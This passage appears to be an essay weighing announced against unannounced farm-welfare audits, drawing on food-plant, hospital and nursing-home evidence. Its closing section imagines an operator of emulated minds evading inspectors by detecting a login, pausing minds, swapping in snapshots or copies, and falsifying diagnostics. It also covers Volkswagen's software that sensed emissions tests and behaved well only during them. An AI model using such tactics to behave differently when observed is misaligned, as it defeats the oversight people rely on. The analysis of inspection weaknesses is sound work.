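A certification body could phone the farmer in January to explain what the assessor will want to see, without giving a date, and then send someone at any time before June. This would give the farmer most of the reassurance the commissioners wanted.

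Unannounced visits could still add to the strain, especially for farmers who work alone and would have to be ready every morning. But farmers fear a "make or break" audit mainly because of what they can lose. The commissioners also recommended that a non-compliance should not immediately cut off a farm's market unless it concerns food safety or is otherwise serious. Under that rule, a farmer found with wet bedding would have to replace it but would not lose the milk contract. The commissioners hoped that assurance would become a "365-day-a-year rolling activity", with assessments as "spot checks" on it. They had remote data in mind, but the description also fits the purpose of unannounced visits.

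### What had changed by late 2026

By late 2026 Red Tractor had done more to shorten its standards than to reduce its visits. AHDB had endorsed the recommendations on risk and prior contact in a single sentence each and left the schemes to carry them out. In its March 2025 reply, Red Tractor made these recommendations a priority and promised to work with certification bodies on the information farmers get before a visit. It conceded that it did not yet recognise low-risk farms in its risk-based regime.

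The commissioners wanted less frequent audits for consistently compliant farms within two years, by January 2027. Red Tractor's pig-sector pilot was still only a plan in March 2026. The scheme said that longer gaps between audits would need the agreement of certification bodies, UKAS (which accredits them) and the whole food chain. Retailers may hesitate to agree because they rely on the certificate for their own due diligence.

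Carrington (2026), in *Red Tractor revises beef and lamb standards to shorten audits*, reported in October that Red Tractor had cut requirements for dairy farms and for English beef and lamb farms. In November the scheme proposed removing about a quarter of its crop standards and audit points, according to FarmingUK's *Arable farmers could see quarter of Red Tractor requirements scrapped* (2026). Shorter checklists could help the animals if assessors spend the extra time in the sheds, but assessors might leave earlier instead.

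In his final monitoring report, published in May 2026, Llewellyn welcomed Red Tractor's progress but found schemes at very different stages, according to Food Management Today's *Industry welcomes FAR monitoring report but highlights work still to be done*. He also warned schemes not to blame their certification bodies, since the schemes appoint them. The unions said that farmers still faced excessive audit pressure, according to FarmingUK's *Unions warn urgent action needed after final farm assurance report*. Red Tractor's own members seemed happier in its 2025 survey, where 63% of about 2,000 respondents rated audit efficiency good or excellent and 25% rated it fair, according to Red Tractor (2026). Only about 5% of members responded, so they may not be typical.

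### Records and the people who keep them

The best practical argument for booking visits is that an assessor needs documents and someone who can find them. Crowe's answer was to have farms send in their records separately.

The UK Farm Assurance Review recommends that, before a visit, assessors read whatever the farm has put on the scheme's online portal and prove in writing that they have. If the assessor has already read the farm's documents, the person feeding the pigs that morning can open the sheds, and may answer questions more frankly than the manager would.

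Splitting the audit this way need not mean more trips. On the dairy farm that Roe and colleagues observed, records took up the first 45 minutes of a planned 90. A booked video call could cover the records, and an unannounced visit could cover the remaining 45 minutes. The split would also make records harder to falsify. If the farm has already sent in its medicine book, nobody can backdate a treatment for a lame cow that the assessor finds a month later.

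Many farms could not do this yet. By March 2025 Red Tractor's portal held documents for 10,482 sites, roughly a quarter of the membership if each site is one member. In the 2025 survey 46% of respondents said they used it, though survey respondents may be more likely than other members to use a portal. The portal is still optional, and a farm that prefers paper could keep a booked appointment in the office, as long as the assessor looked at the animals on another day.

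Since February 2026 farmers have also been able to upload live photographs stamped with the time, date and place. These are good evidence that a gate has been mended, but not that litter is usually dry, because the farmer chooses when to take the picture. The scheme could fix this by asking at a random hour for a photograph of a particular pen and giving the farmer ten minutes to send it.

### Disease and safety

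An appointment lets a farmer warn the assessor about an outbreak, a dangerous bull or heavy machinery at work in the yard, but the farmer can also give these warnings at the gate. An assessor's dirty boots are equally dangerous whether or not the visit was booked. If there is disease on the farm, the assessor can leave, though the trip is wasted. The scheme can ask for a vet's confirmation so that farmers can't easily use disease as an excuse.

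The assessor's safety is harder to dismiss as a reason to book visits. *Official and private animal welfare inspectors' perception of their own on-site inspections* (Lundmark Hedman, Ewerlöf and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey carried out in Sweden in April and May 2021. The questionnaire went to all 254 official inspectors, of whom 108 replied, and to 30 assessors who work for private schemes, of whom 22 replied. Among the official inspectors who replied, 85% had faced threats at least sometimes and 21% had met physical violence. Among the private assessors, 29% had faced threats and none had met violence.

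Official inspectors make more unannounced visits, so surprise might be part of the reason. But they also follow up complaints, visit pet owners and represent the state, and the researchers caution that these differences may explain some of the contrast. A farmer who needs a certificate also has a strong reason to be polite to the assessor. The survey therefore can't show that a private scheme would put its assessors in danger by no longer phoning ahead. A scheme could still send two people to farms where somebody has been aggressive before.

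### Whether notice helps farmers improve

In the same survey, 76% of official inspectors and 76% of private assessors agreed that giving notice makes for a more pleasant atmosphere and a better dialogue with the animal keeper. Asked about unannounced inspections, 47% of inspectors and 48% of assessors agreed that they promote animal welfare more effectively.

These answers are compatible. If 47 of 100 official inspectors preferred unannounced inspections for the animals' sake and 76 preferred announced ones for the conversation, at least 23 held both views. The remaining 53 on the first question did not necessarily think announced inspections worked better, since respondents could also choose a neutral answer. The figure for private assessors is fragile, because two assessors answering differently would have moved it by almost ten percentage points. Most of the private assessors inspected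 farms for KRAV, an organic standard, and only two covered Arla's Arlagården programme. Both groups were giving opinions about what works, without measurements to base them on.

Good dialogue is most valuable when farmers break rules because they don't understand them. Both groups said that farmers and horse keepers fail to comply mainly because they don't know the rules well enough or lack the practical or financial means to follow them. If they are right, patiently explaining the rules will often do more for the animals than catching someone breaking them. A farmer who feels ambushed may not listen to the explanation.

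However, assessors can give only limited help. Assessors for Red Tractor and RSPCA Assured may not advise on how to fix a non-compliance, although Winspear adds that other RSPCA Assured staff will guide members. In Sweden, only six of 21 private assessors thought they were allowed to advise on the measures needed to comply. The help assessors can give is mostly explaining what a rule means and why it exists. This can wait until they have seen the animals, so an assessor who arrives unannounced can inspect the sheds first and still spend an hour talking with the farmer.

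The Review also proposed that farms keep the same assessor for longer, within the accreditation rules. A familiar assessor might notice that a herd is thinner than last year, but might also find it awkward to fail a farmer after several friendly visits. Red Tractor's limit of three routine visits in a row by the same assessor seems a fair compromise.

### The complaint from official inspectors

Swedish official inspectors had a low opinion of private audits. Their main concern was that private assessors too often ignored obvious welfare problems. One wrote that it was "very common" to find "obvious or major" deficiencies on farms that a private company had recently inspected. Only 3% of official inspectors thought that the two groups generally reached the same result on similar requirements, compared with 52% of private assessors. Even among the private assessors, 62% disagreed that they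 were the stricter group.

Advance notice may be part of the reason. All 21 private assessors who answered said that most people they met at planned inspections kept their animals well, as one would expect from assessors who mostly see farms that have had time to prepare. Only 66% of official inspectors agreed, but they often visit farms because of complaints, so they see worse places, and they probably remember the ones that had just passed an audit.

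It would help to know which problems the assessors missed. Advance notice could explain why they missed wet bedding, but not why they missed badly overgrown hooves, which take months to develop. Lundmark Hedman and colleagues found that private companies and official inspectors rarely tell each other what they find. Only one official inspector in 98 said that private companies usually reported non-compliances to the authorities. If the two groups routinely exchanged reports, they could compare results for the same farms and see how much had changed between visits.

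### Do audits work, or do better farms join?

The strongest evidence for the present system comes from British government inspections, in which scheme members do considerably better than other farms. These inspections take place on different days from the assessor's visit, so membership should make little difference if farms put on a good show for the assessor and relaxed afterwards.

Clark, Crump and colleagues (2016), in *Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes results in better compliance*, studied 54,201 welfare inspections that the Animal and Plant Health Agency and its predecessor made between 2007 and 2013. They matched these with the membership lists of farm assurance, organic and herd-health schemes. Farms in at least one scheme passed about 90% of the time and the others about 80%. The exact counts give a slightly wider gap:

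| | Inspections | Broke the law, no suffering seen | Broke the law, suffering seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not known to be in a scheme | 38,131 | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| In at least one scheme | 16,070 | 8.1% | 2.9% |

Scheme farms were 56% less likely than other farms to have a breach without visible suffering, but only 38% less likely to have a breach with visible suffering. These raw rates are not adjusted for the reason for each inspection, and inspections prompted by complaints have worse results than random checks.

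The researchers therefore adjusted for the reason for the visit, the species, the number of animals inspected, the country, the year and whether the farm claimed subsidies. After adjustment, the odds of failing for farm assurance members were 0.57 times those for non-members (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.63). A farm that would otherwise have a 20% chance of failing would have about a 12.5% chance at that ratio. The true difference may be larger, because some of the "non-members" probably belonged to schemes that shared no data.

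An earlier project by the same university, Defra's *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance*, found a similar pattern in inspections from 2003 to 2008. The ratios were 0.4 for poultry, 0.5 for cattle, 0.6 for sheep and 0.7 for pigs. The interval for pigs reached 1.0, which would mean no difference.

Neither project can show that the audits caused the difference, because careful farmers may be more likely to join, as the Defra report notes. Clark found that membership of a herd-health scheme, where farmers pay for disease testing, had a ratio of 0.55, almost the same as farm assurance. If testing blood or milk is associated with as much legal compliance as a yearly audit is, the kind of farmer who signs up may matter more than the audit. But 61% of the herd-health members were also in farm assurance schemes, so the two results overlap, and disease testing may itself improve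 welfare.

Clark and colleagues, however, found no link between a farm's welfare results and whether it kept to unrelated rules, such as those on ear tags. If scheme members were simply more conscientious, there should be such a link. The researchers note that this is a crude test, because more than half of the farms they could match had broken one of those other rules.

The best way to settle the question would be to follow the same farms before and after they joined. The inspection data allowed little of this, because inspectors had visited 74% of the enterprises only once. I suspect both explanations are partly true.

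Since 2012 the government has used scheme membership to decide which farms to inspect. The cause hardly matters for that purpose, because members are a lower risk either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses these numbers to defend booked audits.

The comparison is between farms in schemes and farms outside them, so even if audits account for the whole difference, it doesn't show whether unannounced audits would have done better than booked ones. Clark and colleagues warned that if every livestock farm had to pass a planned inspection to keep a licence, some farmers might move the animals they didn't want inspected to land elsewhere. An assessor could catch some of this by counting the animals against the herd register.

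## What notice changed in Finnish food plants and Danish hospitals

No published study appears to compare announced and unannounced audits of the same farms. Crowe's review of RSPCA Assured found no difference in the totals, but it compared different farms on different checklists. The best measurements come from other kinds of inspection. Finnish food plants failed more than twice as often when the inspector came without warning. In a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, inspecting without notice made almost no difference.

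The nearest evidence from farms is weak and unexpected. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control*, which covers dairy farms, reports that official inspectors had 2.16 times the odds of finding at least one non-compliance when they had notified the farmer. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and in a second analysis notice had no effect on the number of non-compliances. Inspectors gave notice in only 11% of cases, presumably for a reason, perhaps because they planned a long inspection and needed the farmer's help. Inspectors find more in a longer inspection.

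The type of barn, which a farmer cannot change in response to a call announcing an inspection, had a clearer effect. The odds of finding a non-compliance were 2.58 times as high on farms with tie-stalls, where cows stand tethered, as on farms with cubicles.

### Which faults notice removed in Finland

Kosola and colleagues compared 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced routine inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants between 2016 and 2019. Inspectors grade each item they check from A to D. An A means full compliance, and a B means minor faults that don't threaten food safety. C and D are failing grades and lead to a follow-up inspection. The whole inspection gets the worst grade given to any item.

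Plants received a failing grade in 6.7% of announced inspections and 16.4% of unannounced ones. The researchers did not test the difference statistically because many plants appear in the data several times, but a gap this wide across 3,757 inspections is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The grades for individual items show how the plants probably used their advance notice. In this table, "any fault" means any grade below A.

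| Item | Failing grade, announced | Failing grade, unannounced | Any fault, announced | Any fault, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work clothes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| Hygiene in storage | 0.6% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| Cleanliness and order of premises | 0.8% | 3.6% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Maintenance of premises | 1.6% | 4.8% | 20.2% | 36.2% |
| Sampling and the plant's own tests | 2.4% | 5.3% | 16.3% | 18.6% |

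Kosola and colleagues emphasise the failing grades, which were 7.8 times as common without notice as with it for work clothes, 9.2 times for storage, 3.1 times for maintenance and 2.2 times for sampling. The figure for work clothes is fragile because it rests on about five failing grades without notice and two with it. Including every fault gives much larger counts and a similar pattern. Faults were 2.5 times as common without notice for work clothes, 1.8 times for maintenance and only 1.1 times for sampling.

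This fits the idea that advance notice mostly removes faults that can be fixed quickly. A worker can put on a clean coat in a minute, and a manager can have a storeroom tidied in an afternoon, but a plant that skipped its bacterial tests in the spring can't go back and do them in June.

Some of the gaps are harder to explain this way. Failing grades for temperature control during processing were three times as common without notice, and those for keeping clean and dirty work apart were six times as common. Kosola and colleagues suspect that some managers tolerate these faults to save money, or don't understand the risk. If so, a manager may follow the rule when an inspector is due and stop afterwards. The farm equivalent would be running a fan on audit day and leaving it off the rest of the week to save electricity.

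The length of the warning probably matters too. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of food businesses by Nwako, in which a day's notice affected the grades but an hour's notice left too little time to correct faults. Even an hour matters on a farm, where some fixes take minutes, but the finding suggests that the 24-hour call before a German programme audit lets farmers correct more faults than the half-hour call in New Zealand.

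### Whether inspectors surprised the worse plants

Finnish inspectors chose which plants to inspect without notice. Only 22% of the inspections were unannounced, although EU law makes that the default, and inspectors may have picked the plants they trusted least. If so, some of the gap between announced and unannounced inspections would exist even if notice had no effect.

Differences in plant type explain little of the gap in failure rates between announced and unannounced inspections. Meat plants, which fail more often than fish or dairy plants, made up 49% of the unannounced inspections and 39% of the announced ones. If the announced inspections had covered the same mix of plants as the unannounced ones, their failure rate would have been about 7.4% instead of 6.7%.

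A plant's record could matter more. Plants that got an A at one inspection failed the next one 5.3% of the time, and plants that got a B failed 16.8% of the time. That difference would explain the whole gap if inspectors had visited only B plants unannounced and phoned ahead only to A plants, but they can't have sorted plants that neatly. If 60% of the plants visited unannounced and 45% of the others had a B, their records would explain less than two percentage points of the gap, which is almost ten.

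The sampling results are also evidence against heavy selection, because plants inspected without notice were hardly more likely to have sampling faults. But inspectors checked sampling at only 23% of unannounced inspections, against 37% of announced ones, so, as in Crowe's review, the two kinds of visit did not cover quite the same things.

Dairy plants were an exception to the general pattern, getting an A slightly more often without notice (68.1%) than with it (66.1%). Failing grades were still twice as common without notice, at 5.5% against 2.7%, but the 5.5% represents only five inspections. Most dairy plants did well either way, so they had few problems to hide when given notice.

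The best evidence that some Finnish businesses clean up before announced inspections comes from restaurants. *Efficacy of disclosed food safety inspections in restaurants* (Kaskela, Sund and Lundén, 2020) compared the first routine inspections of 8,139 restaurants in 2017 and 2018. About 22% failed unannounced inspections and 10% failed announced ones, almost the same ratio as in the food plants. Three-quarters of the restaurant inspections were unannounced, so inspectors can't have been reserving surprise visits for a few restaurants they suspected.

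Kaskela and colleagues then looked at whether good grades lasted. Items graded A at an unannounced inspection were more likely to keep that grade at the next inspection than items graded A at an announced one (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.48 to 2.05). Their odds of dropping to a failing grade were about half as high. If inspectors had mainly used unannounced inspections on bad restaurants, those restaurants should have lost their good grades more often. The result makes much more sense if some restaurants tidied up before announced inspections to get an A, then let their standards drop.

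Part of the gap may still be innocent, because a manager is more likely to be present at an announced inspection and can answer questions that a cook couldn't. Restaurants did much better with notice on staff training and labelling, where spoken answers help, so an unannounced grade can be too harsh on these items. The manager's presence doesn't explain why clothes were also cleaner at announced inspections.

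### Whether an announced inspection teaches more

Supporters of announced inspections argue that they help managers run safer kitchens. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2007) calls this "active managerial control", meaning that managers prevent problems instead of waiting for an inspector to find them. Los Angeles County combined unannounced inspections with ones that owners could request, certificates for food handlers and public posting of the results.

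Some farming bodies defend booked visits as a chance to learn, and the data from Finnish restaurants partly test that claim. If managers learn more from a booked conversation, restaurants should correct more faults after an announced inspection than after an unannounced one. Kaskela and colleagues found no such effect overall, and only one item showed a significant benefit when they examined the items separately. They could not control for inspectors' reasons for giving notice, which might have hidden a real benefit, but these data don't support the farming bodies' defence.

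Kaskela and colleagues still see a place for announced inspections that concentrate on guidance. They suggest following a random selection of these with an unannounced inspection within a few months. A farm scheme could easily do the same. Farmers would get the guidance and know that an auditor might soon return to see whether it had worked.

### The Danish hospital trial

Randomisation prevents inspectors from choosing whom to surprise. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a cluster-randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. It tested accreditation, the hospital counterpart of farm assurance, in which visiting "surveyors" check a hospital against written standards. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals, rather than single wards or patients, with twelve getting an unannounced survey and eleven an announced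 one.

Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and assumed that the survey would take place in the two days before it. The surveyors kept to that schedule for the announced group but arrived about three months early at the other hospitals. Each team, a doctor and a nurse, spent two days checking wards against 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety.

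The surveyors made 16,202 usable measurements, about 700 per hospital. Hospitals complied on 96.0% of them without notice and 96.5% with it. After adjustment, compliance was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower without notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had planned for a much bigger effect, a doubling of non-compliance from 5% to 10%. They also found no significant difference on the safety standards that a hospital could lose its accreditation for failing.

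The trial may be less precise than that interval suggests. Measurements from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 700 of them are worth fewer than 700 independent ones. With m measurements per hospital and a correlation of ρ between them, the usual formula divides the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The researchers planned for a correlation of 0.01, which would have left the equivalent of about 2,000 independent measurements. They found 0.11, which leaves about 200. If that correlation applies to the pooled result, the margin of error is closer to plus or minus five points than two, and the trial could have missed much of the effect the researchers were looking for.

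The hospitals had almost no reason to prepare, which is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to farms. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. Managers who knew the date may have ignored it, particularly since Danish doctors were already complaining about the time accreditation took. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that some had deliberately done nothing to prepare but could not confirm them. A dairy farmer who may lose the only available milk buyer has much more reason to prepare.

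The trial is more useful on the practical objections to unannounced audits. The surveyors reported no trouble finding staff or data at the unannounced surveys, and managers and staff received them well. Hospitals are staffed day and night, so this supports unannounced audits of large pig units more than of part-time beef farms.

### Visiting the same place with and without notice

Three smaller studies compared announced and unannounced inspections of the same places, a comparison that farm assurance lacks. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) covers Dutch nursing homes that had an unannounced inspection and later an announced one. The unannounced inspections revealed neither more risks nor different ones, but they gave a better insight into the care residents received. The announced inspections were better for assessing how a home was organised.

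The announced inspections apparently did not find fewer risks, although they came second and the homes had had time to correct whatever the first inspections found. That time should have reduced the number of risks even if notice had no effect. Either the risks were slow to correct, or the announced inspections were thorough enough to find others. The study was exploratory, and Klerks and colleagues found only three relevant articles when they searched for earlier research on the question.

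In an Australian trial in 2009, 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices got two days' notice of an accreditation survey instead of the usual four months or a year. In *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a review for Australia's hospital safety commission, Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues (2017) report that the ratings were similar overall to each organisation's previous ones. But more organisations fell below the threshold for accreditation, mainly because they did worse on clinical standards, while ratings for administration barely changed.

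The trial was small and the organisations were not chosen at random, so the result is only suggestive. It still shows that totals can be similar when the results within them differ, as may have happened in Crowe's review. On a farm, the clinical standards would correspond roughly to the condition of the animals and the administrative ones to the paperwork.

In the third comparison, by Fiene in 1996, inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of American childcare centres that had had an announced inspection within the previous six months. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues, centres that had done well with notice did about as well without it, while those that had done badly did even worse.

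Chance alone would tend to make the poor performers look a little better at the second inspection, because some of them did badly at the first through bad luck. They looked worse, which makes staging a more plausible explanation. The result gives some support to Red Tractor's choice of farms for spot checks, because the places that hid the most were already among the visibly poor ones, though it can't rule out that a few places stage very well.

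### Before, during and after a survey

The inspections so far show what visitors found, but not how conditions changed between visits. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, tracked 27 measures monthly at a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi, using a random sample of 12,000 patient records. In the year before an announced survey in December 2009, 20 of the 27 measures rose, 13 of them significantly. After the survey, seven measures dropped significantly and the trends in 13 worsened significantly.

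Some of this decline comes from the statistical method, although it looks like a hospital improving temporarily for the survey. Devkaran and O'Farrell fitted one straight line to each measure before the survey and another after it. The share of patients with a completed anaesthesia consent form began at about 55% and rose by five points a month. After 12 months that line reaches 115%, which is impossible, and the reported "drop" of 15 points brings it back to 100%. Similarly, correct marking of the surgical site improved by 5.2 points a month before the survey and then levelled off, which counts as a sharp worsening of the trend.

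Average performance across most of the measures dipped after the survey, then held at about 90% for three years, 20 percentage points above where it had started. So the hospital kept much of the improvement it had made while preparing for a known date. This is the best evidence here for booked audits, but it comes from one hospital with no comparison group, and most of the measures concerned procedures and records. The death rate did not change significantly.

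Part of the lasting gain may come from the accrediting body's rule that a hospital must show a four-month record of compliance before the survey, so it can't leave everything to the last week. A farm scheme could similarly ask for months of mortality and medicine data.

Even a surprise visit changes what people do while it lasts. Hinchcliff and colleagues summarise an American study by Barnett and others of 1,984 hospitals, where all surveys were unannounced. Patients admitted while the surveyors were there were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Since staff had no warning, they probably took more care because they were being watched. Workers in a milking parlour can also take more care when an assessor is present.

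Australia has required short-notice assessment for public and private hospitals since 1 July 2023, although Hinchcliff and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the research was too limited to show which method worked better. They had suggested using short-notice surveys alongside booked ones. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, give 48 hours as an example of short notice. They also list ways in which hospitals have gamed assessments, such as distracting the assessors and putting the most compliant staff on the rota. Hospitals could still change the rota within 48 hours, though they would not have time to rebuild a ward.

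Scanlan and colleagues are collecting data at two Queensland hospitals for the 12 months before the hospitals' first short-notice assessments and the six months after, but have no results yet. The study has no comparison hospitals that keep the old system, so it will be hard to separate the effect of short notice from other changes over the same period.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to farms

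The Finnish and Danish results are easier to reconcile than they look. Notice changes what an inspector finds only if people can correct the fault in time and think it worth the trouble. Suppose that a share q of faults are quick to fix and that a share m of places bother to fix them before a visit. If the two are unrelated, an announced inspection finds this fraction of what an unannounced one would:

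1 − qm

For work clothes in Finland, almost every fault is quick to fix, so q is close to 1. If notice explains the whole gap, about 60% of the faults disappeared before announced inspections, so m is about 0.6. For sampling, both q and the gap are small. In the Danish trial, m may have been close to zero, in which case it hardly matters how quickly the hospitals could have fixed faults.

On farms that depend on certification, m is probably high because the farmer has so much to lose, so the Finnish food plants are a better guide than the Danish hospitals. The overall gap between announced and unannounced results would depend on the farm's mix of faults. An unannounced assessor should find wet bedding and closed popholes much more often than an announced one would, as with work clothes, but thin cows and overgrown hooves about as often, as with the missing tests.

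These comparisons provide more evidence about detection than about deterrence. Denmark had never held unannounced hospital surveys before the trial, so no hospital had spent years expecting one. The American accreditor introduced them in 2006, but Ehlers and colleagues report that studies of hospital performance since then have given no clear picture of the effect. None of these studies measured whether sites that can be inspected without notice do better on ordinary days than sites that are always told the date in advance.

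The Finnish data offer some evidence that the time between inspections matters. Food plants that got a failing grade had gone 5.9% longer since their last inspection than plants that got an A, or about eight days on an average gap of 137 days. For a plant's own listeria tests, the difference was 27%. Kosola and colleagues think that businesses let costly testing lapse when nobody reminds them, and an inspector can catch that whether or not the visit is announced. The restaurants showed no such effect, but the result for food plants is a reason for Red Tractor to be careful with its plan for longer gaps between audits.

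A farm scheme could settle whether notice changes what auditors find by repeating the Danish trial with audits that carry the usual penalties. It would choose at random which farms got notice and use the same checklist for both groups. Based on the spread in Crowe's results, about 330 farms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a non-compliance per farm. RSPCA Assured has some 4,000 members, which is easily enough for such a trial.

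Deterrence would take longer to test. The scheme could tell half its farms that every visit for the next two years would be unannounced, keep booking visits to the rest, and then compare the two groups' death rates and the injuries that vets find at slaughter. A difference would mean that the animals in one group had been living better for months.

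## Inspecting a mind on its operator's servers

A farmer with an hour's notice has time to lay fresh straw but not to fatten a thin herd. If minds ever ran as software, whoever controlled the computers could replace a miserable mind with a contented one in seconds, even after an unannounced inspector had arrived.

### What an emulation is and how it would run

An emulation is a mind produced by modelling a particular brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how someone might build one by scanning a brain in detail, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on hardware fast enough for it to behave essentially as the original did. It uses "simulation" for a model that reproduces only some of the brain's properties, such as its outward behaviour, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes.

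*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a brain emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

A brain model also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days, so their design adds a body simulator, an environment simulator and a managing program that allocates computing power, collects diagnostic data, makes backups and handles security. The operator of the computers would normally control all of these. Each backup is a snapshot from which the operator can restart or copy the mind. An inspector would most conveniently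 meet the mind inside the simulated environment, in a room generated by the operator's software.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) points out that anyone with access to the system running a mind could erase or change the mind, or copy it without detection. Chomanski (2022) quotes this passage in *Sims and Vulnerability* and compares such a mind to a very small child, except that it might have an adult's abilities and stay dependent for its whole existence.

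Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a sufficiently accurate human emulation would be conscious. Others think consciousness may depend on the brain's biology, in which case an emulation would have no welfare to inspect.

### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat validated emulations of worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish as future work. They report that no method had yet recorded every electrical spike in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

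The best-known attempt since then is a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 neurons joined to a simulated body. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly, and Carboncopies, a brain-emulation group, responded by calling for standards for such claims. In its more modest technical account, Eon reports that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs.

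In September 2026 a new map of the male fly's nervous system led hobbyists to connect fly-brain models to video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. Work on humans is at a much earlier stage. Stanford plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, but scientists expect to spend five years collecting the data, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026).

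No public inspectorate for the welfare of software minds appears to exist either. The nearest precedent involves an AI model rather than an emulation. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, interview its model Claude Opus 4 about the model's welfare before release. Anthropic had invited Eleos, so this was closer to an announced audit than an unannounced one.

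Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would need to monitor privately owned computers able to house minds, perhaps through something like a child-protection service. Chomanski doubts that this would work well, citing studies in which child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations earn money and hire competing protection agencies. But a mind can hire an agency only if its operator lets it contact one, and even an operator that let a copy of the mind leave could keep another copy.

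### One visit, step by step

A hypothetical company runs 200 emulated clerks at 1,000 times human speed. It overworks them, and many are in distress. The law allows an inspector to come at any time, and one arrives at nine on a Tuesday morning. The date was drawn by lottery, and nobody else knew it.

When an inspector asks to see the clerks, the company's computers have to process the request before they can display anything, whether it comes over the internet or from a terminal in the lobby. A program can react to the login within milliseconds, and no employee needs to know that an inspector has come.

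The program first pauses all 200 clerks. A paused clerk experiences nothing, so it will not remember the interruption, and the company controls any clock the clerk might check. The inspector sees a loading screen for a second or two.

Clerk 12 has been in distress for 90 days of its own time. At the speed it runs, the distress began at about 6.50 that morning. The program saves the clerk's present state and loads a snapshot from 6.45, so the clerk that greets the inspector sincerely says it is well.

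The suspicious inspector picks clerk 137 at random. The company has no good snapshot of 137, so it copies a clerk it keeps in comfort for visitors and gives the copy 137's name and files. Random choice works on a farm because the cow already has its ear tag when the inspector chooses it, but here the company can attach the label afterwards.

Next, the inspector asks for the workload records and the diagnostic data on distress. Both come from the managing program, which can display whatever figures the company likes. It can also change the inspector's questions on their way to the clerk, or the clerk's answers on their way back. The company might even replace the mind with an imitation trained on 137's old conversations, like the diary model. The inspector could expose the imitation by asking about something the real clerk remembers and the company never recorded, but would need to know the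 right answer from another source.

When the inspector leaves at ten o'clock, the program deletes the stand-ins and restarts the distressed clerks from their saved states. The clerks resume mid-thought and don't know that an inspector came.

### What an hour's delay is worth

Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. A mind running at s times human speed for t hours therefore experiences

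s × t

hours. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's wait like the one Crowe generally allowed on farms gives the mind 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

| Clock time | Experienced at a tenth of human speed | Experienced at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 seconds | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 42 days |
| 48 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.5 years |
| 28 days | 2.8 days | 77 years |

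An operator with no good snapshot could use those 42 days to let an exhausted mind rest. Unlike a thin cow, a mind that runs fast could even recover in the time an inspector spends waiting to be let in.

High speed also makes short lapses serious. If a fault cuts a mind off from its simulated surroundings for five minutes, the mind spends three and a half days in isolation, roughly long enough to impair a human. A yearly inspection would come once every 1,000 years of the mind's experience. To match a farm's one inspection a year, an inspector would have to visit about every nine hours.

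Sandberg and Bostrom warn that early emulations may run more slowly than real brains if computing power is scarce. Slowness would leave less time for recovery, but it would not prevent the swap, because loading a snapshot takes the same clock time however fast the mind runs afterwards.

The clerk's speed also makes conversation awkward. A question that takes a human inspector five seconds to ask lasts 83 minutes for the clerk, so someone has to slow the clerk down or speed the inspector up. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector, itself a mind running as software, which would have full access, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

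This would protect the operator's legitimate secrets, and the inspector could work as fast as the clerks. But if the inspector ran on the operator's computers, the operator could pause or copy it as easily as it could a clerk. If the inspector's code were public, a dishonest company could also test many displays against it beforehand and keep one that passed. And an inspector that forgot each visit could not notice that a clerk had changed since the last one.

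### Volkswagen's test-sensing software

Software has already detected official tests and complied only during them, without any human warning. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with such software. In an official emissions test, a technician runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, while the steering wheel hardly moves. According to the agency, the software recognised a test from the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, and then switched the emission controls fully on. On ordinary roads it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

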